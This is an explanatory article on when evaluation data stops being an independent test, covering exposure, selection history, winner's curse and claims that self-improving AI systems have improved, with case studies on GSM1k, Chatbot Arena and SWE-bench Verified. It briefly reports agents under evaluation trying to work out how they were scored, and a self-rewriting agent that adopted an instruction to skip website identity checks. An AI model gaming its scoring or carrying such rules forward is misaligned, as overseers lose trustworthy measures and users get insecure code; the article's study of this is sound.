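# When evaluation data stops being an independent test: exposure, selection history and claims that a new version is better

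## What an independent test is, and what it means to claim that a new version is better

In machine learning, an evaluation is an experiment that estimates how well a system performs some kind of task. Developers collect a sample of tasks, run the system on them and count the successes. They use the count to report how good the system is, and usually also to decide what to build next. These uses conflict, because a test gives an unbiased estimate only if it was not used to develop the system. This holds whether the system is developed by people or by a program that edits its own code and keeps the edits that score well, as some AI agents of 2025 and 2026 do.

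Suppose a team has a question-answering system, version A, that correctly answers 800 of a set of 1,000 questions. The team reads the 200 failures, changes the prompts and some of the code, and calls the result version B. B answers 820 of the same questions correctly. What has the team learned about B?

B answered 820 of these questions correctly, but users will ask different ones. We want to know B's population performance, which is its expected score over all the tasks users will bring, in the proportions they bring them. Nobody can observe this directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger unseen collection, so the sample score (800 out of 1,000 for A) is an estimate of performance on the whole collection.

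The standard error measures how far off such an estimate tends to be. For right-or-wrong scores the formula is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share correct and $n$ the number of questions. For A that gives $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, and the usual 95 percent interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 77.5 to 82.5 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives 10,000 as the number of examples needed for a 95 percent interval of plus or minus one point in the worst case, when a system is right about half the time.

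The formula also assumes that the questions were drawn independently of one another, which is often untrue. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems, each in ten languages. Using real model scores, Miller got a standard error of 0.86 points when he ignored this grouping and 1.62 when he allowed for it.

### The independence condition

All of this assumes that the team settled the system first and that the questions came from outside. Let $H$ be the full history of a system up to the moment its builders freeze it, meaning that they record it and make no later changes. $H$ includes the training data, the code, every score that anyone looked at and every decision that followed. The independence condition is that, given $H$, the test items are still a random draw from the target population. Someone who knew all of $H$ would then be no better at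 guessing what is in the test than someone who knew only the population.

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the short form: a score on held-back data is a valid estimate because the predictor is independent of that data. The condition gives unbiasedness in one line. Write $f$ for the frozen system, $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ for the test items, $s(f, Z_i)$ for the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}(f)$ for the average score and $\mu(f)$ for population performance. Then

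$$E[\bar{s}(f) \mid H] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E[s(f, Z_i) \mid H] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu(f) = \mu(f).$$

We can always split the average into its terms, but replacing each term by $\mu(f)$ requires the condition. Once $H$ is given, $f$ is fixed, and the condition ensures that each $Z_i$ is still an ordinary draw from the population, so the expected score of $f$ on $Z_i$ is the population average.

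The step is valid for A, provided that nothing about the 1,000 questions had reached the team before. It fails for B because B's history contains the failed questions word for word. Given that history, those questions are no longer random draws, and B's expected score on one of them is just how well B does on that particular question, which need not equal $\mu(B)$.

The proof's failure doesn't make B's score of 82 percent wrong, but we can't tell from that score whether B is better than A on new questions. If the team found a real bug, B may be two points better on new questions too, or more. But suppose the same scores came from B gaining 70 questions that A had failed and losing 50 that A had answered correctly. The team read only the failures, so it had studied all 70 of the questions B gained and none of the 50 B lost. If the fixes only patch the questions the team studied, then on new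 questions the losses will recur and the gains won't, and B is the worse system.

Reading the test questions is the most direct way to break the condition, but seeing only the scores can also break it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe model building as a closed loop between the practitioner and the test set, in which every model after the first may depend on the earlier scores and therefore on the sample. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a teaching note, gives an example in which a researcher sees only the total score. The researcher's method scores 64 percent on 100 test items, against 68 percent for a rival. The researcher changes a setting, tries again, and after eight experiments reaches 77 percent. Both methods have a true accuracy of 70 percent throughout, and the changes in settings only affect which of the doubtful items the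 method gets right.

Secrecy alone doesn't restore the condition either. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a small counterexample. An examiner picks one task at random out of $N$ and never reveals it. Candidate 1 can do only task 1, candidate 2 only task 2, and so on. Each candidate on its own passes with probability $1/N$. But each rejection rules out a task, so after $j-1$ rejections the next candidate passes with probability $1/(N-j+1)$. One of these nearly useless candidates is certain to pass by the end. Independence depends on whether the outcomes of earlier tests have become part of the history of the system now under test.

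A set of questions may therefore be fresh for one team's system and stale for another's. It goes stale for a whole lineage, meaning the system and the earlier versions, code, data, memories and human decisions it descends from. Independence also does not correct for a sample drawn from the wrong population. In another of Lu's examples, a biased measure shows a gain every time while real performance in use falls, and more data only makes the false conclusion look firmer.

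### Development, validation and audit data

Textbooks have long split data by purpose. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) quotes Ripley's 1996 definitions: a training set is used to fit the parameters, a validation set to tune them, and a test set "only to assess the performance of a fully-specified classifier." Those definitions suit a single model built once, but for a sequence of versions it is safer to ask who may see the data and when.

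Builders, or the program that proposes changes, may freely read a development set's questions, answers and transcripts. They use a validation set to compare candidates during development. Even if they never see its questions, the validation set is part of selection because its scores decide which candidates survive. An audit set is kept entirely separate from the lineage until the candidate and the analysis plan are both frozen.

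*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) uses almost exactly this layout. It gave language models 24 hours to improve a small agent by retraining it, rewriting the code around it, or both. It divided each pool of tasks into "visible", "selection" and "test" portions in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2. The models could read the visible tasks and the agent's transcripts on them, but they received only scores from the selection tasks. The platform ran the test tasks only after a model had submitted its final agent. One final agent solved 42 of 51 selection tasks and 22 of 51 test tasks. The gap is 39 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so luck in drawing the tasks is a poor explanation, though one case isn't enough to determine how much of the gap came from selection.

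A file's name is not a reliable guide to the role its data plays. The team's 1,000 questions were an audit set for A and became development data when the team read the failures. If the team had looked only at the total score before building B, the questions would have become validation data. The file would have been called "test" in each case. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, describes a test set used this way as an implicit part of the training process. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that test sets are "seldom true test sets", because many researchers have already used them, and recommends using the old test set for validation after each round of a benchmark competition.

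In medicine, validating a diagnostic tool means confirming that the finished tool works, which machine learning calls testing. Walston and colleagues point to a well-known 2016 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on detecting eye disease, which used "tuning set" for what machine learning calls the validation set and "validation set" for the final test set. A later group that reproduced the work went back to the machine learning terms.

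"Audit" is no more reliable as a label. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) study agents that write both their own policies and their own tests. They add an outside check, which they call an audit, that compares the candidate with the incumbent (the version now in use) on hidden instances every round. The agent cannot see the instances or the scores, but the result determines which version the next round starts from, so the check serves as a validation set. Lu similarly says that a hidden audit reused across proposals still needs an argument for its validity. Guo, Cao and colleagues also keep a separate final evaluation, which does serve as an audit.

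### What "better" has to specify

If the team now announces that B is better than A, it is making a succession claim, a claim that a later version is better than, or no worse than, an earlier one. To be testable, the claim needs a named predecessor, a population of tasks, a metric and a margin. The predecessor must be named because "better than before" can mean better than last week's version or better than one from a year ago. The metric includes the conditions of scoring, and in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) ask for equal evaluation budgets and a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one that guided development. The margin is how much better the new version must be, or how much worse it may be and still pass.

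The natural way to test such a claim is to run both versions on the same items and look at the differences item by item. Take the earlier numbers, but suppose this time that the 1,000 questions are fresh for both versions. Both answer 750 correctly and both fail 130. B alone succeeds on 70 and A alone on 50. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls these fixes and breaks, and the gain is fixes minus breaks over the number of items: $(70-50)/1000$, or 2 points. Each item contributes $+1$, $-1$ or $0$, so the standard error of the gain is

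$$\sqrt{\frac{(70+50)/1000 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.011,$$

about 1.1 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give about 1.75. The pairing helps because A and B mostly find the same questions easy and the same ones hard, and that shared difficulty cancels in the difference. Miller calls it a "free" reduction in variance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise recommends pairing as a general practice.

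A gain of 2 points with a standard error of 1.1 is only suggestive, since the 95 percent interval runs from about $-0.1$ to $4.1$ points. The verdict depends on the margin in the claim. The result supports "B is no more than one point worse than A" but not "B is at least one point better". "B is better" just misses on the two-sided interval but passes a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. A team that chose between those tests after seeing the result could pick the answer it wanted, so the analysis plan has to be frozen along with the candidate. Lu's conditions for a valid comparison are stricter than most practice. The history must fix the candidate, the incumbent, the criterion, the sample size and the required gain before anyone draws the sample, and the paired differences must be independent of one another given that history.

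This arithmetic cannot detect whether a test has stopped being independent. The formula gives the same 1.1 points in the original example, where the team had studied the failures. The condition also applies to the incumbent, A. If the team had picked A out of fifty variants because it scored best on these questions, A's score would be biased upward, and the comparison would be biased against a B whose score was not inflated.

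### One update, a chain of versions, or the procedure itself

Claims that a new version is better vary in scope. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, distinguishes claims about an individual update, about successors, and about the mechanism that produces the updates.

So far, the claim has been about one update, that version B is better than version A. A claim about a chain of updates is that the current version is still better than the first after, say, ten replacements. Ten separate reports of progress don't establish this, because each has its own error and a later change can undo an earlier one. Pu and colleagues want evidence that the later version inherited the change and uses it, and that the gain is still there when measured again. If the claim is that performance rose along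 the way, Chen and colleagues ask for an audited score for every retained version on a fixed audit set, with those scores kept out of the loop.

The most ambitious claim is that the procedure for making improvements has itself improved. A better final product is weak evidence for this, as a toy example from Chen and colleagues shows. Two systems both score zero, but the second is easier to improve, so any improver will raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. If an old improver works on the first system and a new improver works on the second, the new one will appear better by 0.7, even though the two improvers are equally good. The remedy is a swap test, which means giving both improvers the same starting system and budget, then auditing what each produces.

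Chen and colleagues also counted how often researchers supply such evidence in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Sixty percent of the studies evaluated systems on tasks that had played no part in selection. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared procedures from identical starting points at a matched budget. The 60 percent figure is probably too high, because an AI assistant did most of the first-pass coding, and the share was 45 percent in a random sample that a person coded independently.

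The unit of evidence also depends on the claim. Ten thousand fresh questions can measure one final system's performance to within a point, but for a claim about the procedure, the run that produced that system is a single observation. Estimating how reliably the procedure produces gains takes several independent runs from the same start, each with its own audited result. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies reported two or more.

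## How a test result reaches later versions, and what that changes

The team that built version B read 200 failed questions word for word, but exposure is often much less direct. Exposure means any flow of information from an evaluation set, or from results on it, into a lineage. It can happen even if no developer opens the file of questions.

### Routes into a lineage

The best-known route is training data. Language models learn from text collected from the web, where many evaluation sets are posted, often with their answers. Developers commonly drop training documents that share long runs of words with a known test, but this misses paraphrases. Test data can also leak into training when the two sets have no rows in common. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project to recognise songs in concert recordings, where each row of data was a pair of performances. No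 row was in both the training and the test data, but the same performance could be in a training pair with one partner and in a test pair with another, so the model was trained on performances that were also in the test.

Developers also carry information from the test into later versions when they read individual failures, as the team did before building version B. Meiklejohn also counts less obvious reactions to a result, such as excluding short tracks that hurt the score or stopping work once the score looks acceptable. An AI agent that reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version carries information over in the same way a developer does.

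Test results can also reach later versions through total scores. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can keep whichever one scores best on a benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, mention this as one way a model could do better on a test than on similar new questions, even if no test item was in its training data.

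Some teams hide the score and report only whether a candidate passed. That result still affects later versions, because developers try something else when a candidate fails and build the next version from one that passed. Each pass or fail becomes part of the selection history, meaning the results that influenced which versions the developers made, kept or discarded.

Later versions also inherit prompts, code and stored data. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that rewrites its own instructions. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates. In response, the agent added a standing instruction to skip checking websites' identities. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

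An agent's memory can have the same effect even if it stores no answers. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a document search system that remembers earlier queries and what it retrieved for them. They kept the documents, index and queries fixed and changed only whether the memory could include queries from later in the test. Access to later queries raised recall, the share of relevant documents found, by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points, although the memory never recorded which documents were correct. A memory limited to past queries made this system worse than having no memory at all, and including later queries hid between a third and a half of that harm.

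Files computed from test data are easy to overlook. Under Meiklejohn's rule, they take on the role of the data they came from, so a threshold chosen on test results contains information from the test. The project deleted 1,120 such files, some because of a leaky split and others because of an unrelated measurement error. Before the deletion, one integrity check had compared a stored value with a value recomputed from a saved baseline, and the two matched because both came from the same contaminated computation.

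Developers also train models on text that other models have written. If the first model has learned a test's answers, its outputs may pass them on even if a search of the second model's training data finds no test questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect something like this happened with a mathematics model called Math-Shepherd. It was one of the most overfit models they examined, meaning that it did much better on the public test than on new questions, but it showed little sign of having memorised the test's text. They guess that information about the correct reasoning came in through a reward model, a separate model that scored Math-Shepherd's reasoning steps during training, but they did not test this.

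Published leaderboards spread results to people who never ran the test. A team that copies the top entry's prompt style is basing that choice on the test scores. Agents may also look for information about scoring on their own. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents under evaluation at OpenAI had been trying to work out how they were scored.

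### How much each release can reveal

A released test result can reveal at most $\log_2 m$ bits, where $m$ is the number of different results that could have been reported, because $k$ bits can distinguish only $2^k$ messages. For a test of 1,000 items, each marked pass or fail, the limit is about 10 bits if only the total score is released and 1,000 bits if the mark for every item is released.

| What the builders learn | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
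|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1 bit |
| Total score | 1,001 | about 10 bits |
| Pass or fail on every item | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 bits |

The amount is usually lower because builders can partly guess the result. If they expect about 800 passes and treat the items as independent and equally hard, a total score gives them about 5.7 bits on average, and a full list of marks gives them about 720. Someone who also reads the questions and model answers can learn much more than 1,000 bits.

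Small disclosures about a test add up. If Lu's examiner has one secret task out of 1,000, the first rejection reveals about 0.0014 bits. After 999 rejections, the candidates' builder knows which task it is and has learned about 10 bits in total. A total score can also reveal which individual answers are correct. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a developer can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the total goes up or down. By repeating this for each question, the developer can recover the whole answer key in about a thousand submissions.

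These numbers limit how much results can influence development, and the largest possible bias grows with them, but they don't measure how much influence the results actually had. A team may receive a thousand marks and ignore them, or use a single accept-or-reject decision to choose between two very different systems.

### Fresh for one lineage, spent for another

Whether the 1,000 questions are fresh depends on the lineage of the system being tested. They might have the following history.

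| Month | What happens | What the questions can show |
|---|---|---|
| January | The team freezes version 1, then runs it on the questions for the first time | An unbiased score for version 1 |
| February | The team reads the failures and builds version 2 | Whether version 2 fixed those failures |
| March | The team builds version 3 from version 2, without looking at the questions again | Whether version 3 still handles them, but not how well it does on new ones |
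| April | An unrelated company, which knows neither the questions nor the results, freezes its own system and runs it | An unbiased score for that system |

Nothing that happens after January spoils version 1's score, because version 1 was already frozen. Version 3's March score is compromised, even though nobody opened the file while building that version, because it contains fixes the team made in February in response to these questions. To learn whether version 3 is better than version 1, the team needs questions that influenced neither version.

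*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies the same rule to agents that modify themselves. A candidate changed because of an audit result needs either a new sample or a method that accounts for reusing the old one.

Meiklejohn lists several steps that therefore don't provide a new start: opening a new branch of the code, deleting the result, forgetting the exact score and asking a different agent to rerun the script. Version 3 still contains the February fixes after any of these. Going back to version 1's code would remove the fixes, but the same people would make the next changes, and they know what failed. An outside group could start from version 1 and still use the questions as an independent test, if it had learned nothing from the results and had not picked version 1 because of its score.

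Whether data still counts as an independent test also depends on the claim. In Meiklejohn's example, a developer has used a concert recording to tune a song recogniser, so the recording can no longer confirm that the recogniser works. It can still be used to study how to remove crowd noise, provided that the study's methods and measurements don't rely on choices based on the result already seen.

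### Hard cases

If a custodian runs the test but neither shares the score nor acts on it, no information from the test reaches later versions, so the questions are as fresh for the next version as they were before. Most custodians do share the score or act on it. If the custodian decides whether the version ships, the builders learn at least that decision, and they may learn much more if the custodian also advises them on what to work on next.

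Running the test can also reveal the questions to the model's developer, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs only there. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with a private set of arithmetic problems. They believed that companies don't normally train on such traffic, but they held back a few extra problems in case the set leaked.

Exposure through shared staff is harder to judge. An engineer who read the February failures may join another company and work on a system with no code in common with version 3. A lineage includes human decisions, so the engineer can carry exposure to the new system. But if everything anyone learned from a test counted as exposure, no test in a small field would be fresh for anybody. The independence condition suggests counting only knowledge of the sample, such as knowing that this test has a dozen questions about leap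 years. Knowing that users often ask about long documents is knowledge of the population, and leaves the test items a random draw. In practice a person's knowledge mixes the two, and Meiklejohn's policy is to treat ambiguous cases as exposed.

Two products can also share a base model, a general model that each company adapts. If the base model's training data included the test questions, both products are exposed, even if neither company has heard of the test. Comparing the products doesn't reliably cancel the effect of this exposure, because one company's changes may bring out memorised answers better than the other's. But if one company later reads the test failures and changes only its own product, that change doesn't affect the other product.

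The remaining case is data that builders have seen but apparently not used. For example, a team may have glanced at the score and then carried on with a plan it had already written.

### Is being seen enough?

In a closely related debate, philosophers of science have long asked whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the author built the theory to fit it, which they call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out two main views of what makes evidence novel.

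The temporal view, which the entry attributes to Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, is that evidence is novel only if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. The objection is that this makes a theory's support depend on when the evidence became known. Astronomers already knew how Mercury's orbit behaves when Einstein developed general relativity, but he did not use that behaviour to construct the theory, and the theory implies it. Cases like this led Elie Zahar and others to the idea of use-novelty, under which evidence is novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if the theorist already knew it.

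John Worrall's stricter version depends on whether the theorist needed the evidence to build the theory. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can work it out from the bands of light and dark that appear when the light passes through two slits. Those bands support the completed theory, with the wavelength added, only if there is separate reason to believe that light is a wave. If the completed theory also correctly predicts what happens with one slit, that result supports it unconditionally. Worrall gives no weight to whether the theory or the evidence came first. Patrick Maher had used the example of someone who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses. We would trust that person's prediction of the hundredth more than that of someone who recites the 99 results afterwards. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall replies that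 Maher's account, properly analysed, gives the order of events no scientifically significant role.

Deborah Mayo thinks the data used to build a hypothesis can also support it, provided the test is severe, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed had it been false. For example, if someone computes the average of a class's test scores and proposes that number as the class average, the hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data could hardly support it better. Colin Howson makes a similar point about drawing tickets from an urn. After many draws, the share of black tickets drawn is good evidence for a hypothesis about the urn that was built from that share. But Mayo objects to searching through data for a hypothesis. In a study that compares many childhood experiences with many later traits, some strong correlations will turn up by chance, and picking them out afterwards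 does not test them severely.

Mayo's class average is a claim about the students who supplied the scores, so its equivalent in machine learning is a claim about the test questions, not about users' questions. Howson's urn example does infer from a sample to a population, and the inference works because the hypothesis has only one number to fit and there are many draws. A team that uses 1,000 questions to set one threshold is in a similar position and will probably do little harm. A team that rewrites its code in response to 200 failures has much more freedom to fit the sample.

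Critics of use-novelty mainly object that it makes support for a theory depend on the theorist's state of mind. Jarrett Leplin doesn't see how a theorist's hopes and intentions could bear on whether a theory is well supported. John Maynard Keynes thought the advantage of prediction was an illusion, because people who propose a theory before the evidence arrives usually have other reasons for it, and those reasons provide the extra support. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give what seems the most useful answer for software. Knowing how two theories were built adds nothing if we can see how closely each fits the data and how many adjustable parts each has. When we can't see that, knowing that a theory predicted the data is a reason to think its author didn't overfit. Nobody can tell by inspecting a large language model how much of it was fitted to a given test, so its history matters.

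A test that has been seen can still, in principle, give an unbiased score if the builders would have made the same system whatever the result. An automatic build that can't reach the test file meets this standard, and someone can check that it does. It is much harder to show that a person meets it. A team that saw a good score and changed nothing still used the test if a bad score would have led them to make changes. People also adjust to what they know without noticing. The philosopher Michael Gardner concluded that, in practice, we should judge theories by what the theorist knew, because we can't reliably establish what the theorist used. Meiklejohn's policy for ambiguous cases applies the same rule to software. Following it will sometimes mean discarding a good test, but that does less harm than trusting a bad one.

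### Three documented cases

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored over 95 percent on it. That year, Zhang and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the new problems to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. In a timed test, people solved about as many new problems as old ones.

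Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Exposure had inflated some scores, but those scores still reflected real ability in arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, dropped by 6 percent but still solved over half of the new problems.

Memorised questions explain only part of the gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign of having trained on it, tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd had a large gap but little sign of having trained on the questions. Searching the training data for test questions can therefore flag a model whose score isn't inflated, and can also miss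 an inflated score.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard where a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. It should be harder to expose because new questions arrive all the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that some companies were privately testing several unreleased variants with no obligation to publish every score. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of these variants, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best one, but not how much it gained from that opportunity.

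The size of the advantage is disputed, and neither side is neutral. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product. The study's simulation does little to settle the dispute because the text reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

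Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap. They do, and this random variation is what lets a company benefit from keeping the higher of two such scores. One pair isn't enough to estimate how large the effect usually is.

The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still lets companies test several variants privately. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, because the company chose the variant before anyone cast those votes. It does not address the data that companies get from private testing. Under the same policy, Arena shares conversations from those tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

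To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training mix. A language model then judged each copy's answers against those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from Arena.

| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
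| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data didn't help on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard and uses no human votes. The training data and the test questions also came from the same community, so the model may simply have learned what those people ask and like, which would be a real improvement for them. Some of their questions even recur, with 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 repeated word for word in January 2025. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that a high-scoring model is better in general more than the claim that Arena's users prefer it. Singh and colleagues point out that a company could benefit without training on the conversations, for instance by using them to decide how much of each kind of other data to include.

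The third case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The bug reports and human-written fixes are public, in code that many companies train on. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

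OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 turns per task to draw out details that those models could only have learned in training. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given little more than the task's ID number. This is strong evidence that all three companies' models had been exposed to some of the tasks. It is weak evidence of the extent of that exposure, because OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks for which the questioning worked or the number of points that exposure added to any model's score.

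Engineers also reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. These flaws made it easier to see when a model was relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one, the tests required an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentioned roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

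OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less exposure, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It also counts about 30 percent of the newer tasks as broken, and new questions don't help much if the answers are marked incorrectly.

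### What exposed data can still do

Data that can no longer independently test successive versions of a system is still useful for most daily development work. Developers have to read a system's failures to find out why they happen, and the exposed questions are the ones to read. Those questions can also go into the training data.

Test cases that an earlier version handled also make good regression checks. Developers rerun them to see whether a change has broken anything. If version 3 fails a question that version 2 answered, the team has a specific failure to investigate. If version 3 passes them all, the team knows that those cases still work but learns little about others.

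Bad results on exposed data deserve more trust than good ones. Exposure usually pushes scores up, so a system that does poorly on questions its builders have studied for months will probably do no better on new ones. But a failure counts against the system only if the marking is right, and the marking in SWE-bench Verified was often wrong. A candidate may also lose to the incumbent and still be better if the team chose the incumbent for its high score on the same questions.

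A single failure can refute some claims. If a company says that its agent never deletes files without asking, one case in which it does is enough, even if the developers have run that case a hundred times before.

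## How selection inflates a score

Suppose a team improves an agent in weekly rounds. Each week it builds several candidates, runs them all on the same 200 tasks, and replaces the incumbent if the best candidate beats it. After a few months the agent's score has risen a lot. Some of the rise may be real, but three separate errors could also have contributed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as causes of false promotion, which is replacing the incumbent with a candidate that isn't truly better.

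Picking the best of several candidates causes one error, because the highest scorer is probably lucky as well as good. Testing many times causes another, since every weekly decision is one more chance to be wrong. The remaining error comes from adaptive reuse. From the second week on, the team designs candidates in response to earlier results on the same 200 tasks, so the candidates gradually come to fit those tasks.

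Drawing 200 new tasks every week would remove only the error from adaptive reuse. The team would finish its candidates before each week's draw, so it couldn't fit them to the new tasks. But luck would still inflate the top score among several candidates, and repeated testing would still raise the chance of a false promotion. If the team ran one valid test a week at the 5 percent level, and no candidate was ever better than the incumbent, the chance of at least one false promotion in 20 weeks would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent.

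The simplest standard remedy for repeated testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error by the number of tests, so the team would run each of its 20 tests at the 0.25 percent level. If the team tests several candidates a week, each one counts as a test. The correction assumes that the candidates don't depend on the data used to test them. As *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* points out, it stops working when analysts use earlier results on the same data to choose what to test next.

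### Picking the best of many

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an example with 50 candidates and a test of 200 items. Every candidate has a true accuracy of 86 percent. On average, the highest score among them is 91.2 percent.

To derive this, let $M$ be the number of items that the best candidate gets right, and let $F(s)$ be the chance that a single candidate gets $s$ or fewer right. $M$ is at most $s$ only if all $k$ candidates get $s$ or fewer, so if their scores are independent, $P(M \le s) = F(s)^k$. The average of a count is the sum of its chances of exceeding 0, 1, 2 and so on, which gives

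$$E[M] = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \left(1 - F(s)^k\right).$$

With $k = 50$, $n = 200$ and binomial scores at 86 percent, the sum comes to 182.5 items, or 91.2 percent. A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer. The standard error of one candidate's score is $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14/200}$, about 2.45 points, and the largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.25, so the expected best score is $86 + 2.25 \times 2.45 = 91.5$ percent. This estimate is slightly too high because scores this close to 100 percent have less room to rise than to fall.

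The team in this example lost nothing by choosing the top scorer, since any of the 50 would do equally well in use, but the score it reported is too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in randomised experiments, distinguishes the winner's curse, which is how far the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, from regret, which is how far that true value falls short of the best option's. Here the winner's curse is 5.2 points and the regret is zero. When candidates differ in true performance, a team can suffer from both.

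An ordinary error bar doesn't correct for this inflation. In a worked case that Baygin and colleagues built from these numbers, the winner scores 92.0 percent on the reused test but 86.0 percent on a separate set that nobody had opened. The 95 percent interval around the winner's reused-test score runs from 88.0 to 95.5 percent, which excludes the true value. The interval accounts for chance in drawing the 200 test items, but not for choosing the winner from 50 candidates.

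The figure of 91.2 percent assumes independent scores, but Baygin and colleagues note that real ones are usually correlated. Candidates from the same team share most of their code and tend to fail on the same items. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, we can split each candidate's luck into a part shared by all candidates and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so only the separate part can favour one candidate over another. The standard deviation of that part is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times that of the candidate's total luck. In the earlier comparison of versions A and B on fresh questions, the correlation between their results was 0.61. With fifty candidates correlated that strongly, the inflation would fall from a little over five points to a little over three.

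Real differences in ability reduce the effect further, because luck matters most among candidates that are nearly tied. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation at the top of a leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI stopped using. The leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2 percent. If all 173 were equally good and their scores independent, the best score would be about 4.9 points too high. Xu and colleagues estimated that it was 0.9 points too high.

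They estimated the 0.9 points by drawing random subsets of the tasks, ranking the entries again on each subset, and measuring how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled the result down, since smaller samples are noisier. Each task kept the results of every entry, so the method preserves any correlation between entries. The estimate covers only luck in the choice of tasks and leaves out anything the models had memorised. Even so, 0.9 points matters on this leaderboard, because seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

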